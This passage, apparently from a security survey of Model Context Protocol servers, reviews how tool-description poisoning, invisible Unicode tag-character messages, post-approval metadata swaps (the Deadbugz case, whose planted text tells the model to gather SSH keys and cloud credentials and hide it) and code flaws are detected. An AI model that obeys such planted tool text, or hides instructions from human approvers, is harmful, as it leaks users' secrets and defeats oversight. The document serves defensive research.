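Another of Invariant Labs' rules flags any description with instructions that interfere with the agent's course of action. Invariant Labs' reason is that tools should be at the agent's disposal and not give it instructions. This is too broad as a definition of poisoning, because descriptions are meant to influence what the model does. A calendar tool's author might write that the model must look up the user's time zone first, or that it is important to give dates in a certain format. Both are instructions, and the second includes a word on the warning list. An honest author might also mention another server's tool because the two work well together.

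A planted instruction differs from a helpful one mostly in whose interests it serves, and the wording may not reveal that. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant-booking tool that requests sensitive health information, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. A malicious operator could collect medical data this way, but a good restaurant also wants to know about allergies. A scanner that flags every such request will catch the malicious ones but annoy honest developers.

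A filter can reduce false alarms by requiring two signals at once. Rashidi built a simple keyword filter to stand in for the ones that MCP clients use. It raises an alert only if a text contains both a commanding word or phrase and a sensitive term, such as a word for credentials. The filter flagged none of 25 harmless descriptions, but Rashidi wrote them by hand and makes no claim about real traffic. Even for a random sample, zero alerts out of 25 would be compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 11%.

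The published word lists suggest that the filter would flag some harmless tools. The lists include "must" among the commanding words and "https://" among the sensitive terms, so the sentence "The address must start with https://" would raise an alert, even though a developer might well write it to make a tool safer.

People who see many false alarms tend to silence them. mcp-scan lets users whitelist a tool, which then appears in green even if the scanner detects issues. An auditor who inherits scan results should check which tools are green because they were whitelisted.

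### The test with 120 malicious servers

Zhao and colleagues tested mcp-scan and AI-Infra-Guard in September 2025 on servers they knew to be malicious. They wrote a generator that assembles servers from harmless and malicious parts, and used it to produce 120 working servers, ten for each of twelve categories of attack. The categories correspond to the places where an operator can hide an attack: the launch configuration, the start-up code, and the metadata, code and output of various components.

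Zhao and colleagues counted a detection only if the scanner identified the actual attack. If it reported an unrelated weakness in a malicious server, they counted a miss. For mcp-scan, they accepted any explicit flag marking the server or one of its tools as dangerous. For AI-Infra-Guard, which they ran with GPT-4o as its language model, they read the report.

mcp-scan detected 4 of the 120 servers, or 3.3%. That figure is a little unfair to it, because most of the attacks were in places that it wasn't designed to examine. All four detections involved poisoned tool descriptions. If they came from the ten servers in the category for tool metadata, as seems likely, the scanner caught 40% of the attacks it was built for. Ten servers are very few, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Still, a specialised scanner probably missed more than half of the cases in its own speciality.

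AI-Infra-Guard did far better overall, but no better on tool descriptions. The table shows how many of the ten servers in each category it detected, for the eight categories that concern metadata or code.

| Component | Attack in the metadata | Attack in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Server as a whole | 0 | 10 (start-up code) |
| Tools | 4 | 7 |
| Resources | 0 | 10 |
| Prompts | 5 | 10 |

In total, the language-model scanner found 37 of the 40 attacks in code and 9 of the 40 in metadata. It also caught 8 of 10 malicious launch configurations, 7 of 10 attacks in the output of resources and 2 of 10 in the output of tools. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the scanner reliably detects malicious commands and injected code but often misses subtly misleading text.

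The test has several limitations. It included no harmless servers, so it could not measure a false positive rate, and a scanner that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The ten servers in a category were also not independent attacks. For instance, the generator had only five malicious launch commands and seven malicious start-up snippets, so some servers must have shared the same command or snippet. Zhao and colleagues wrote all the attacks themselves, which may have made them harder or easier to find than real criminals' attacks.

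Cost is another obstacle. Each AI-Infra-Guard scan took around ten minutes and cost about $0.50, and the results were unstable. At that price, scanning the 21,643 servers that Kraishan counted in the public registry would cost nearly $11,000, and the operator would have to repeat the scans as servers changed.

The September 2025 figures are poor estimates of how either scanner performs today. Agent Scan now covers prompts and resources as well as tools, so its score on the same servers could be quite different. Its documentation lists the threats it looks for but gives no detection rates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might make AI-Infra-Guard much better at judging text. Zhao and colleagues said they would publish their generator once a venue accepted the paper, which would let others repeat the test on newer versions.

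A poisoned description that a scanner misses can do damage. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested one server with poisoned tool metadata on ten combinations of application and model, with 15 attempts on each. The attack succeeded in 89.3% of attempts on average. When they replaced one application's default system prompt with the one from the code editor Cursor, the success rate with GPT-4o fell from 100% to 6.7%. The application can therefore provide some protection against descriptions that a scanner has passed, though this result is for one attack and one model.

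### Text that the approver cannot see

Many applications ask the user to approve a server's tools before the model can use them. The user sees their metadata as displayed text, while the model receives the underlying characters. MCP does not require the two to match.

Rashidi's study, from July 2026, shows how the tool description a person sees can differ from the one the model reads. Computers store every character as a number, and the Unicode standard specifies which number represents which character. One block of Unicode, the tag characters, was originally used to mark what language a text was in. Fonts in ordinary terminals, chat windows and code editors have no visible shapes for these characters, so the software usually displays nothing, not even an empty box. The model's software still converts the numbers into the units that the model processes, as it would for any other text. An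 attacker can therefore add a hidden message in tag characters after an innocent description, and the person who approves the tool sees only the innocent part.

To test the prediction, Rashidi implemented eight ways to plant hostile text or settings in what a server sends, and passed them through a real MCP client and server. All eight ended up in the text sent to the model. Four got past the keyword filter, and only the version in tag characters was also invisible to the approver. The results were the same with three Python libraries for building servers, as expected, since such libraries are meant to deliver the text unchanged.

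Rashidi tested whether the hidden message would be delivered, but not whether any model would decode it and act on it. The "approver" was software that removed invisible characters, not a person looking at a real dialog, so the finding about visibility rests mainly on how fonts treat the characters. Rashidi knows of no mainstream client that makes these characters visible, but did not audit particular products.

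A scanner can detect hidden characters much more easily than persuasive English. It works on the stored text, so it can search for the characters directly, and legitimate descriptions almost never need them (a few flag emoji are an exception). Rashidi recommends that approval dialogs either show a visible placeholder for each hidden character or refuse the metadata. Signing the metadata would not help, because a signature can confirm who published a description but doesn't reveal what is hidden in it.

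Users can also miss visible text, for instance in the sideways-scrolling dialogs that Huang and colleagues found. Three of Rashidi's techniques got past the keyword filter in plain text, so a person could spot them, but only by reading the whole schema.

### Fingerprints of approved metadata

The checks described so far apply only to the text that was scanned. To detect later changes, a scanner can keep a hash of each tool's metadata. A hash is a short value calculated from a text, and changing even one character of the text changes the hash. The scanner stores the hash when the user approves the tool and recalculates it the next time it lists the tools. If the two hashes differ, it warns that the tool has changed and that this could be a rug pull. Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* calls this method tool pinning.

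Comparing fingerprints requires no judgement about meaning, so an attacker can't get around it with clever wording or invisible characters. One of Rashidi's test servers offers a tool for listing directories. On the second request for the tool list, the tool's name is the same, but its description now includes an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials. Comparing fingerprints would catch this change immediately. The protocol itself did not require a new approval. Rashidi reports that it required one for none of the eight techniques tested, but only one of those techniques changes its metadata after approval, so the result covers a single case.

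The method works only if the first version is safe. If the text was already hostile when the user approved the server, the scanner stores that text's fingerprint and reports no change on every later scan. An attacker who is confident of passing the first inspection has no reason to change the text afterward. Fingerprints can therefore supplement the first inspection but not replace it.

A mismatch also doesn't show whether a change is malicious. If tool definitions change as often as the registry entries that Kraishan studied, users will see many warnings and may start to approve changes without reading them. Storing the approved text along with its fingerprint would help by letting the user see exactly which words are new.

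A fingerprint only detects changes to the parts of a tool it covers. A fingerprint of the description alone would miss an instruction added to the schema, where two of Rashidi's techniques place instructions. A fingerprint of the full metadata still doesn't cover the code. In 2025, an update to a counterfeit package called postmark-mcp made it secretly copy outgoing emails. An operator can make a change like that without changing the metadata, so the fingerprint will still match.

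### Deadbugz

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a server that was built to pass a first inspection. Researchers at Pillar Security found it in August 2026. The server, named productivity-suite, offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. Both worked normally. The server counted each client's tool calls and began returning different metadata after the third. The new metadata contained instructions for the model to look for SSH keys, Amazon cloud credentials, shell history and Kubernetes configuration, and to conceal this from the user. Pillar's researchers triggered the change with three harmless requests and confirmed that the behaviour matched the server's public source code.

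The attacker tried to spread the server through GitHub pull requests, which propose changes to someone else's project. One account submitted 23 to unrelated AI and developer projects within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen added the server's web address to a project's MCP configuration, four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine, and two were submissions to directories. When Pillar reviewed them, 19 were closed, four were still open, and GitHub showed none as merged. Fogel's report does not establish that anyone lost data.

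A scanner that connects, lists the tools and disconnects makes no tool calls, so it would have received only the harmless descriptions. Repeating the scan every day might not have helped, because the server counted each client's tool calls separately, and a scanner with its own connection would probably have stayed at zero. Its fingerprints of the harmless text would have matched each time, even while the user's application was receiving the hostile version.

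A tester can make several harmless calls before listing the tools again, as Pillar's researchers did. This is worth adding to any scan, but a tester can't know how many calls are enough. It is more reliable to compare definitions in the orchestrator, which has access to the text that the model is about to receive. Fogel recommends that clients store a fingerprint at approval, show the user any change, and require a new approval before the changed tool can influence sensitive actions. Adversa AI's *Top MCP security resources* (2026) advises comparing definitions on every reconnection. That could be too late for a server like this one, whose metadata changed during ordinary use, so the orchestrator would have to compare every new tool list before passing it to the model. mcp-scan also has a proxy mode that monitors live traffic between client and server, which is at least the right place for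 such a check.

The comparison must cover prompts as well as tools. Deadbugz also changed its prompts, and the exchange Fogel published shows the hostile instructions arriving in a prompt. A client that fingerprinted only tool definitions would not have detected those changes.

Anyone who read the server's public source code could have found the counter and the hostile text without making a call. But for the 17 projects whose configuration pointed to a remote address, the attacker controlled what ran there and could have replaced it at any time.

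## Comparing a tool's description with its code

A tool description can be false even if it contains no planted instructions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that places orders on a trading exchange. Its description said that the user would have to approve an order before it went through, but the code submitted the order immediately. A scanner that reads only metadata would find nothing to flag in that description, and a user would probably find it reassuring. The model picks a tool and the user approves it based on the description, but the code determines what the tool does.

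### Undeclared behaviour, broken promises and excess privileges

Undeclared behaviour is anything significant that the code does but the description omits. One tool in the same study was described only as echoing a message, but it also returned a secret key from the server's environment. A broken promise is a limit that the description states but the code doesn't enforce, as with the order tool. Another example is a database tool that was described as executing queries "safely" but ran any SQL it received and saved the changes.

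Shi, Zhang and colleagues define inconsistency formally, writing Φ for what a tool does and Ψ for its effects on the environment, such as changed files or transmitted data. A tool is inconsistent if its claimed and actual functions differ (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) or if it has effects that its description doesn't disclose (Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim). A description may still disclose effects that never occur, so a developer could avoid the second kind of inconsistency with a sweeping warning that the tool may modify files, without making the tool any safer.

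Excess privilege is a different problem, because the description may be accurate. A tool that adds files to a Git repository needs access to that repository, but a local server normally runs with all of the user's file permissions. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines Reach(t) as the set of file reads and writes that an attacker could cause by influencing tool t's arguments, and B(t; d) as the set that the tool's metadata and its deployment d justify. The tool has the flaw if Reach(t) includes anything outside B(t; d). The code determines Reach(t), but someone has to decide what belongs in B(t; d), and the description is often little help.

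### How much descriptions say

Shi and colleagues, whose dataset of disclosed vulnerabilities appeared earlier, also collected the metadata of 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. They sorted the tools by how much information this metadata gave the model.

| What the text includes | Tool description | Parameter descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative | 0.05% | 9.70% |
| Basic function only | 65.19% | 11.26% |
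| Operational constraints | 27.75% | 77.21% |
| Security restrictions or guidance | 7.00% | 1.83% |

The basic descriptions average about 15 tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence. Parameter descriptions contain more information, but most of it covers things like input requirements. This helps the model write a valid argument, but neither the model nor an auditor can tell from it which arguments the tool should refuse.

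Tool descriptions leave many behaviors unmentioned, which is a problem for any method that checks code against a description, including fuzzers that derive their checks from one. For example, the description of Markdownify's web-page tool neither permitted nor ruled out fetching pages on internal networks. A checker that allows all unmentioned behavior will miss that tool's SSRF flaw and most others like it, but a checker that forbids it will flag almost every tool, because hardly any author lists every log entry and temporary file. The published checkers mostly use a language model to judge what a reasonable reader would expect, so their results depend on that model's judgment.

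This also creates a bad incentive for tool authors to document less, because each safeguard they describe gives the checker a claim to test, and a five-word description gives it almost nothing.

### MCPDiFF and DCIChecker

*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes MCPDiFF, which compares a server's source code with its documentation files, such as the README. MCPDiFF parses the code, works out which functions call which, and follows each chain of calls from a function that no other function calls. A language model summarises what each chain does and, separately, which features the documentation describes. MCPDiFF then converts the summaries into vectors (lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings) and measures how many of the code's features have a match in the documentation.

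Li and colleagues compared documentation with code on 10,240 servers. The documentation covered everything the code did in 5,303 servers and at least 80% of it in another 3,544. Coverage was between 40% and 80% in 1,079 servers and below 40% in 314. These last two groups, about 13.6% of the total, had a substantial mismatch.

That figure is hard to interpret as a measure of risk. The model reads tool metadata, not the README, so a function missing from the README may still be described accurately in the metadata. A function that nothing else calls isn't necessarily a tool either. One case study concerns mcpx-py, a development framework with an undocumented function that can terminate any process. This would be alarming in a tool, but Li and colleagues do not show that a model could call it. They also report no test of MCPDiFF's accuracy against human judgement. Full matches are rarer among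 more popular servers, falling from 53.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars to 29.1% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. This may be because popular projects tend to be larger and have more functions than their maintainers want to list in a README.

MCPDiFF deliberately ignores features that the documentation claims but the code lacks, so it would miss the order tool's absent confirmation prompt. DCIChecker, which Shi, Zhang and colleagues built, checks for both these features and undocumented ones in the code, and *SkillConsist* (2026) does the same for Agent Skills, which are reusable workflows for agents. DCIChecker also starts from the name, schema and description that the model reads for each tool. It finds the function behind the tool by recognising four common ways of registering tools in Python. It then collects that function's code, the project's own functions that it calls (up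 to three levels deep), and a list of sensitive operations such as network requests.

A language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) compares the description with this bundle twice. One prompt asks whether the two are consistent and the other asks whether they are inconsistent, because models tend to agree with a question's framing. If the answers differ, even only on the type of mismatch, a third prompt presents both arguments and asks for a decision.

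Asking twice matters because the first prompt alone found only 47.21% of the mismatches in 400 tools that the researchers labelled by hand. The second found all of them, but about a fifth of its alerts were wrong. The full procedure had a recall of 97.46% and a precision of 96.00%, and it needed the third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools.

The recall figure overstates the share of mismatches DCIChecker would find in ordinary use, because half of the 400 sampled tools were ones it had flagged and half were ones it had passed. In the full dataset, it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged. The reviewers found 5 mismatches among the 200 passed tools. At that rate, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches in the full dataset. It correctly found about 1,830, so its recall was roughly 83%. Because this estimate relies on only 5 missed mismatches, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere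 from about 68% to 94%. The precision figure isn't inflated in this way, because it comes from a random sample of flagged tools.

The same selection favours DCIChecker in comparisons, because the labelled set contains few of the mismatches that it tends to miss. Of the 197 real mismatches, DCIChecker found 192, a re-implementation of MCPDiFF found 90, Agent Scan found 50 and Semgrep found 5, though neither Agent Scan nor Semgrep was designed for this task. DCIChecker still led on 280 artificial mismatches, finding 263 to MCPDiFF's 112. Its weakest category was vague descriptions, where it found 26 of 40, so a tool's author can partly evade it by writing an unclear description.

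The full dataset had 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. DCIChecker could not audit the 2,170 tools with no description. It flagged 1,907 of the other 17,030, which is 11.20% of the audited tools or 9.93% of the total. Flagged tools appeared in 35% of servers, but 183 servers accounted for 60% of the cases.

Most of these cases are not security flaws in themselves. The largest group, at 35.40%, is descriptions of features the code doesn't have, and undeclared side effects make up 24.8%. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates, presumably because someone copied the wrong text. An auditor looking for security flaws should start with the undeclared side effects and with safeguards that are described but missing from the code.

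### Cisco's behavioural analyser

Cisco's scanner uses a behavioural analyser to read source code. According to Cisco, the analyser treats every tool parameter as untrusted and traces it through functions and files to operations such as network calls. A language model then uses this evidence to judge whether the tool's behaviour matches its documentation. This should help detect malicious code hidden in a helper function, since the trace follows the data there. The analyser also looks for misleading safety claims, such as describing a tool as "sanitized" when it doesn't sanitise anything.

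Cisco says the analyser would have flagged a real email tool that secretly copied messages to an outside server. This is believable, but Cisco made the claim after the tool's behaviour was known, and its announcement gives no detection rate or false positive rate.

According to Cisco's package documentation, the comparison uses docstrings, the explanatory text at the top of a Python function. MCP's Python software uses the docstring as the tool's description by default, but an author can supply a separate description for the model to read. An auditor should therefore check that the analyser compared the code with the text the server actually sends.

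### Measuring privileges

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, which looks for risky capabilities instead of contradictions between a tool's description and its code. Its static analysis searches Python code and metadata for keywords and patterns that indicate capabilities such as file writing or command execution. Its dynamic analysis runs the server in a container and sends it hostile inputs, while a monitor in the Linux kernel records the files it opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes. mcp-sec-audit then combines the findings into a risk score and recommends restrictions, such as giving the server read-only access to a folder.

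The static part flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) on MCPTox, a benchmark that tests for poisoned tool metadata, not excess privilege. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard add that the static part detected every sample with an explicit indicator of a capability, but a keyword search does this almost by definition.

They also tried both parts on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The static part flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because it can't analyze JavaScript. The dynamic part flagged all nine, but its monitor may have been scoring the normal activity of any JavaScript server. Five of the JavaScript servers received exactly the same score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages, and an outdated package needn't do anything unusual when it runs. The experiment included no harmless servers that could rule out this explanation.

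Even a perfect list of a tool's capabilities wouldn't identify excess privilege, because that depends on what the tool needs. A text editor has to write files, for example, but a calculator doesn't. Huang, Tang and colleagues try to compare capabilities with needs using MCP-FSD, which estimates what each tool needs. A language model drafts a list of permitted folders from the server's launch settings, the tool's schema and its description, and MCP-FSD adds the files that the code requires to run. It then places a fake credential file outside the permitted area and runs three tests. A hostile call must retrieve the fake credentials when the server runs without restrictions. In a sandbox that enforces the estimated limits, a normal call must still work and the hostile call must fail.

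The team catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries. Of the 4,806 that reached the triage stage, 787 (16.4%) could access files even though that was not their main purpose. Such access is only a screening signal, since some of these servers have good reason for it, such as a memory server that saves its data. The three tests confirmed 150 vulnerable instances. The harmless call serves as a control, because without it a sandbox that blocked everything would appear to be a successful repair.

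In CVE-2026-27735, a disclosed flaw in Anthropic's Git server, the tool for staging files accepted a file from outside the repository, and the tool for displaying staged changes could then reveal its contents. Each tool did roughly what its description said. *ACaM* (2026) criticises description checks for examining one tool at a time, which misses capabilities that appear only when a model chains tools together. Huang, Tang and colleagues found the Git server flaw by testing the two calls as a sequence.

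Their estimate of what a tool needs can be wrong, and it is least reliable when there is little evidence. They treat launch settings and documented workspace folders as strong evidence of the tool's intended limits, and tool names as weak evidence.

### Writing the description from the code

An orchestrator could discard the author's description of a tool instead of checking it. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a replacement from the source code in three stages.

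TRUSTDESC first finds the function behind a tool, gathers the code reachable from that function, and uses a language model to remove branches that the tool never uses. In one spreadsheet server, the code for drawing charts had an optional style setting, but the chart tool never passed a value to it. When this unused code was left in, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly concluded that users could customise the style. In the second stage, a model writes a description from the remaining code. In the third, an agent tests the description's claims by performing small tasks, and TRUSTDESC removes the claims that fail. For example, according to one draft, a tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an error, so the final description requires the model to include the sign.

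Ye and colleagues tested 52 tools from 12 servers on 208 tasks. An agent completed 84.1% of the tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% on average with the generated ones, a gain of seven or eight tasks. Half of the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have slightly favored them. The result still suggests that replacing the descriptions needn't make tools harder to use. With Gemini 3 Flash, each description cost about $0.013 and took 26 seconds to generate.

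Replacing the descriptions also removed the hostile text from all seven publicly known poisoned tools in the test. This is unsurprising, because TRUSTDESC never shows the original description to the model that writes the new one.

A generated description can reveal safeguards too. The formula tool blocked certain unsafe formulas, but its original description didn't mention this. When the tool refused one, the agent wrote the same formula into the spreadsheet with a more general tool that had no such check. With the generated description, the agent could reject the task at the start.

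Missing safeguards are harder to convey in a description. Ye and colleagues removed the security checks from copies of tools, then generated descriptions for both the originals and the copies. When choosing between the two, the agent still picked the unsafe copy 41.6% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. An accurate description of vulnerable code doesn't necessarily make the danger clear, and TRUSTDESC raises no alert. An auditor could compare the generated description with the tool's original one and investigate the differences, though the experiments did not test this.

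### When the source code is missing or misleading

Most of these methods need source code, which was available for 17,919 (84.9%) of the publicly listed servers that Huang, Tang and colleagues catalogued. DCIChecker is further limited to Python, and TRUSTDESC to Python and TypeScript. When an auditor can run a program but not read its code, the main alternative is to observe its behaviour. *ToolGuardian* (2026) combines descriptions with records of system calls and the effects of trial runs, and reports 88% accuracy in vetting tools on that evidence. It reserves source analysis for hidden or conditional behaviour, which trial runs can easily miss. Deadbugz, for instance, behaved normally for its first three calls.

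Published code may also differ from the code that runs. For a local server, the auditor can examine the installed package instead of the repository and block automatic updates. The auditor can do neither for a remote server, so a clean result from DCIChecker applies only to the published program.

The language model that reads the code is also a weak point, because comments and function names can influence its summary of a program without changing what the program does. For example, a developer could write a comment falsely claiming that a function gets the user's approval elsewhere. Ye and colleagues therefore delete comments and docstrings, cut names to 20 characters and filter out promotional words. DCIChecker's published design has no comparable step, and its evaluation did not include tools written to deceive it.

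Ye and colleagues tested an attacker of this kind. Over 15 rounds, a language model kept renaming functions and variables to make a tool more attractive, and the agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time. They found no upward trend and concluded that TRUSTDESC resists the attack. The highest rate may have been luck, but an attacker doesn't need a trend and can publish the version that did best. The experiment also left the tools' behaviour unchanged, because Ye and colleagues exclude openly malicious code and assume that existing scanners will catch it.

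## Tracing model-generated arguments to dangerous operations

A tool with an accurate description is still vulnerable if its code pastes whatever the model writes into a shell command. Researchers were looking for this mistake before MCP existed. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) built LLMSmith, which searches the source code of frameworks such as LangChain that developers use to connect applications to language models. It looks for chains of function calls that start at a function meant for developers and end at one that executes code. The team found 20 vulnerabilities, 13 of which received CVE numbers, across 11 frameworks. They also tested 51 applications and successfully attacked 17.

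*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines call chains with dynamic testing. Its fuzzer, AgentFuzz, works backwards from each dangerous operation and uses a language model to write requests that might lead an agent to it. It then refines the requests based on what happens when the agent receives them. In 20 popular open-source agents, AgentFuzz found 34 new vulnerabilities, which had received 23 CVE numbers by publication.

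The AgentFuzz team also ran LLMSmith on these agents, where it found 10 of the 34 flaws and raised 332 false alerts. LLMSmith did far better on frameworks, where only 13.7% of the chains it extracted were false. A chain of calls shows that one function can lead to another, but an attacker's text may never travel along it. A main cause of the false alerts was that the user did not control the value at the sink. Taint analysis is meant to avoid such false alerts by tracking the value itself.

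### Static scans of MCP servers

Early static analysis of MCP servers was mostly broad and shallow. Wang and colleagues' *MCPGuard: Automatically Detecting Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers* describes no taint analysis of its own. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) presents MCPInspect, which extracts the tools from a server's code and uses Semgrep to look for dangerous functions that the tools' arguments can reach.

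Kumar and colleagues wrote 54 queries for the analyser Joern with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the model the name and description of a weakness, ran the query it produced, and returned any errors until the query worked. This procedure checked that each query ran, but not that it found the right code. Together with CodeQL and Cisco's scanner, the queries produced 15,962 findings, about 84 for each server that had any. Nobody ran the servers to confirm the findings. Five types of weakness account for 75.7% of the findings. Missing authorisation alone makes up 30.4%, and SQL injection, the only taint-style weakness among the five, makes up 6.7%.

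A maintainer who receives 84 unconfirmed findings will probably not read them all. Later systems try to report fewer and better ones, mainly by modelling how MCP servers work.

### Finding where each tool begins

A taint trace has to start at the argument the model wrote. This is easy in the simplest Python servers, because the developer marks a function as a tool with one line above it, and the function's parameters are the tool's arguments. It is harder in many JavaScript servers, such as Markdownify, where one handler receives the calls for every tool and uses the tool's name to decide which code to run.

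In *Unsafe by Flow*, Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026) manually examined 100 Python servers and 100 JavaScript or TypeScript servers. They found direct declarations in 54 of the Python servers but only 30 of the JavaScript or TypeScript servers, 44 of which used the general handler. Many of the remaining servers used custom wrappers or mixed several styles. An analyser that recognises only direct declarations would therefore find no starting point for tracing in a large share of servers.

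The paper's own analyser, MCP-BiFlow, recognises 10 ways of publishing a tool and 16 ways of routing a call to the right code. It combines them into a separate starting point for each tool. When several tools share a handler, it marks only the variables in one tool's branch as sources for that tool. Otherwise, an argument to one tool would appear to reach the sinks of all the others. It also drops values that an attacker can't usefully control, such as the tool's name or an argument limited to a few fixed words. It uses a language model to decide unclear cases.

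Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 publicly confirmed vulnerabilities in MCP servers, and it found 30. CodeQL's default queries found 1, Semgrep 8, Snyk Code 10, and MCPScan (Ant Group's scanner, not Invariant Labs' mcp-scan) 11. The SSRF flaw in Markdownify's web-page tool was among the 32. CodeQL's default queries missed it, but Snyk Code, which has built-in support for some kinds of MCP server, found it.

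The benchmark contains no servers without vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how many false alerts each analyser would raise. The paper is also inconsistent about which two flaws MCP-BiFlow missed. Its text counts a flaw in a server called fetch-mcp as missed, but its list of cases marks that flaw as found and a different one as missed. Neither point changes the main result much. CodeQL is a capable engine, but its default queries found almost nothing.

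Hou and colleagues also ran the system on real servers without the recovery of starting points, and the number of confirmed findings fell from 424 to 287. When they instead removed the language model that helps identify sources, the number fell to 324.

### Sinks and sanitisers

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP, which covers three classes of flaw in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its static phase uses 1,232 lines of custom CodeQL queries with the following lists of sinks.

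| Class of flaw | JavaScript and TypeScript sinks | Python sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 14 | 57 |
| SSRF | 10 | 84 |
| Path traversal | 69 | 133 |
| Total | 93 | 274 |

The lists have to be long because programming languages offer many ways to do the same thing. LLMSmith had only three sinks, which caused 16 of its 25 misses in the comparison with AgentFuzz. A good entry also specifies which argument of the function matters. An attacker who controls the address in a web request can do harm, but one who controls only the timeout usually can't.

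An auditor can't tell from a tool's purpose which dangerous operation its arguments will reach. Hou and colleagues describe a text editor, mcp-server-text-editor, with a command for viewing files. If the path is a folder, the code lists its contents by pasting the path into a shell command. It checks only that the path is absolute, so the shell still interprets any special characters in it. An auditor who expected path traversal flaws and searched only the file functions would have missed this command injection.

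Sanitisers are harder to model than sinks, because the same check can be adequate for one sink and useless for another. For example, escaping special characters protects a shell command but does not keep a path inside a folder. VIPER-MCP therefore has separate rules for each vulnerability class: escaping shell characters for command injection, validating the address for SSRF, and resolving the path to its final form for path traversal.

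These rules work well if the sanitiser is sound. According to Sun and colleagues, the strongest defence against command injection is to pass a program's name and its arguments separately, so that no shell interprets them. An analyser can easily recognise this from the function the code calls. Lists of permitted values work only if they are complete, and a path check works only if it comes after the last change to the path.

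If a rule accepted any validation of an address as a sanitiser, the private-address check in Markdownify's patch would suppress the alert even though the bypasses remained. MCP-BiFlow is more cautious. In its worked example, fetch-mcp, it records a check with the same name, `is_ip_private`, as a guard but still treats the address as tainted. It suppresses an alert only if the guard is effective, for example because the code builds the address from a fixed base, or resolves a path and then confirms that it lies within the permitted folder. It again uses a language model to assess ambiguous guards.

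That last step reduces manual review. When Hou and colleagues removed it, the number of confirmed findings stayed at 424, but 66 findings that the system had rejected became unresolved, and a person would have had to read the code for each one.

### Tying an alert to a tool

VIPER-MCP needs the tool's name to test an alert through a model. Ordinary CodeQL alerts don't include that name, so VIPER-MCP runs a second set of queries, which Sun and colleagues call anchor queries.

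Some of these queries list every function in the program with its name and its first and last lines. VIPER-MCP then looks for the smallest function that encloses the source of the alert. Other queries repeat the search for a route from source to sink and record the names of the functions at both ends. VIPER-MCP matches these records to the original alerts, allowing a difference of one line, and produces a ranked list of tools that may expose the flaw.

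If several tools are plausible, VIPER-MCP keeps a separate entry for each and tests them all. It would presumably have to do this for a server like Markdownify, where the smallest function around the source may be the handler that all the tools share. MCP-BiFlow can resolve more of these cases without running anything, because it works out which branch of the handler belongs to which tool.

### Confirming an alert through an agent

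In its second phase, VIPER-MCP starts the server and connects an agent to it. The agent receives a test request in ordinary language, chooses a tool and writes the arguments, as it would for a user. The monitors on the sink functions record whether the test value arrives, and VIPER-MCP uses this feedback to refine the next request.

The monitoring matters because an agent's account of its actions is unreliable. During testing, VIPER-MCP counts a hit once the hostile value reaches the sink, even if something incidental, such as a missing file, prevents any effect. But Sun and colleagues required an observable effect for the flaws they reported from their large scan.

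One of those flaws was in bytebot, an agent for controlling a desktop computer, with about 11,000 stars on GitHub. It offers 16 tools, several of which do similar things. The tool for writing files inserted the file path it received into a shell command, which ran with full administrator rights inside the software's container. The tool's description did not indicate that it used a shell. Static analysis could trace the file path from the tool's input to the shell command, but it could not establish that a model would choose this tool over the similar ones and pass on a harmful path unchanged.

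The scan of 39,884 repositories found 106 new vulnerabilities, or one for every 376 repositories. Sun and colleagues reported all of them to the developers.

Hou and colleagues found proportionally more vulnerabilities than VIPER-MCP did, confirming 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers across 15,452 repositories, or one path for every 131 repositories. MCP-BiFlow covers SQL and code injection, which VIPER-MCP does not, but these account for only about 13 of the 118. The two studies also examined different collections of servers and used different standards of proof, because Hou and colleagues confirmed their findings by reading code and did not require an agent to trigger them. Either difference could explain the gap. Neither rate estimates how common such flaws are, since both systems miss some.

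The manual review shows how much work the agent replaces. MCP-BiFlow produced 549 groups of related alerts, and the reviewers rejected 431 of them, leaving 118. In the first round, they rejected 122 because the user's input did not control where a request went. They concentrated on the alerts that looked most dangerous, which may be why 111 of the confirmed paths lead to code or command execution and none is a path traversal.

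Confirming vulnerabilities through an agent takes time. On a random sample of 500 servers, VIPER-MCP took 15 minutes per server on average, and over 90% finished within half an hour. The static phase took only 83 seconds of that average, and most of the rest was spent waiting for language models. At that rate, scanning the whole collection would take more than 10,000 machine-hours, though servers without alerts should finish much sooner. An auditor with a handful of servers can easily run both phases. A registry operator may prefer to run the static phase on everything and use the agent only on servers with alerts.

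### What each part contributes

Sun and colleagues removed the parts one at a time to measure how much each contributed. They used 130 servers with known flaws and gave each version the same testing budget.

| Version of VIPER-MCP | Servers with a flaw triggered (of 130) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 120 | 7.7% |
| Alerts not tied to tools | 85 | 34.6% |
| Next request to refine picked at random | 77 | 40.8% |
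| One general method of refining requests | 86 | 33.8% |

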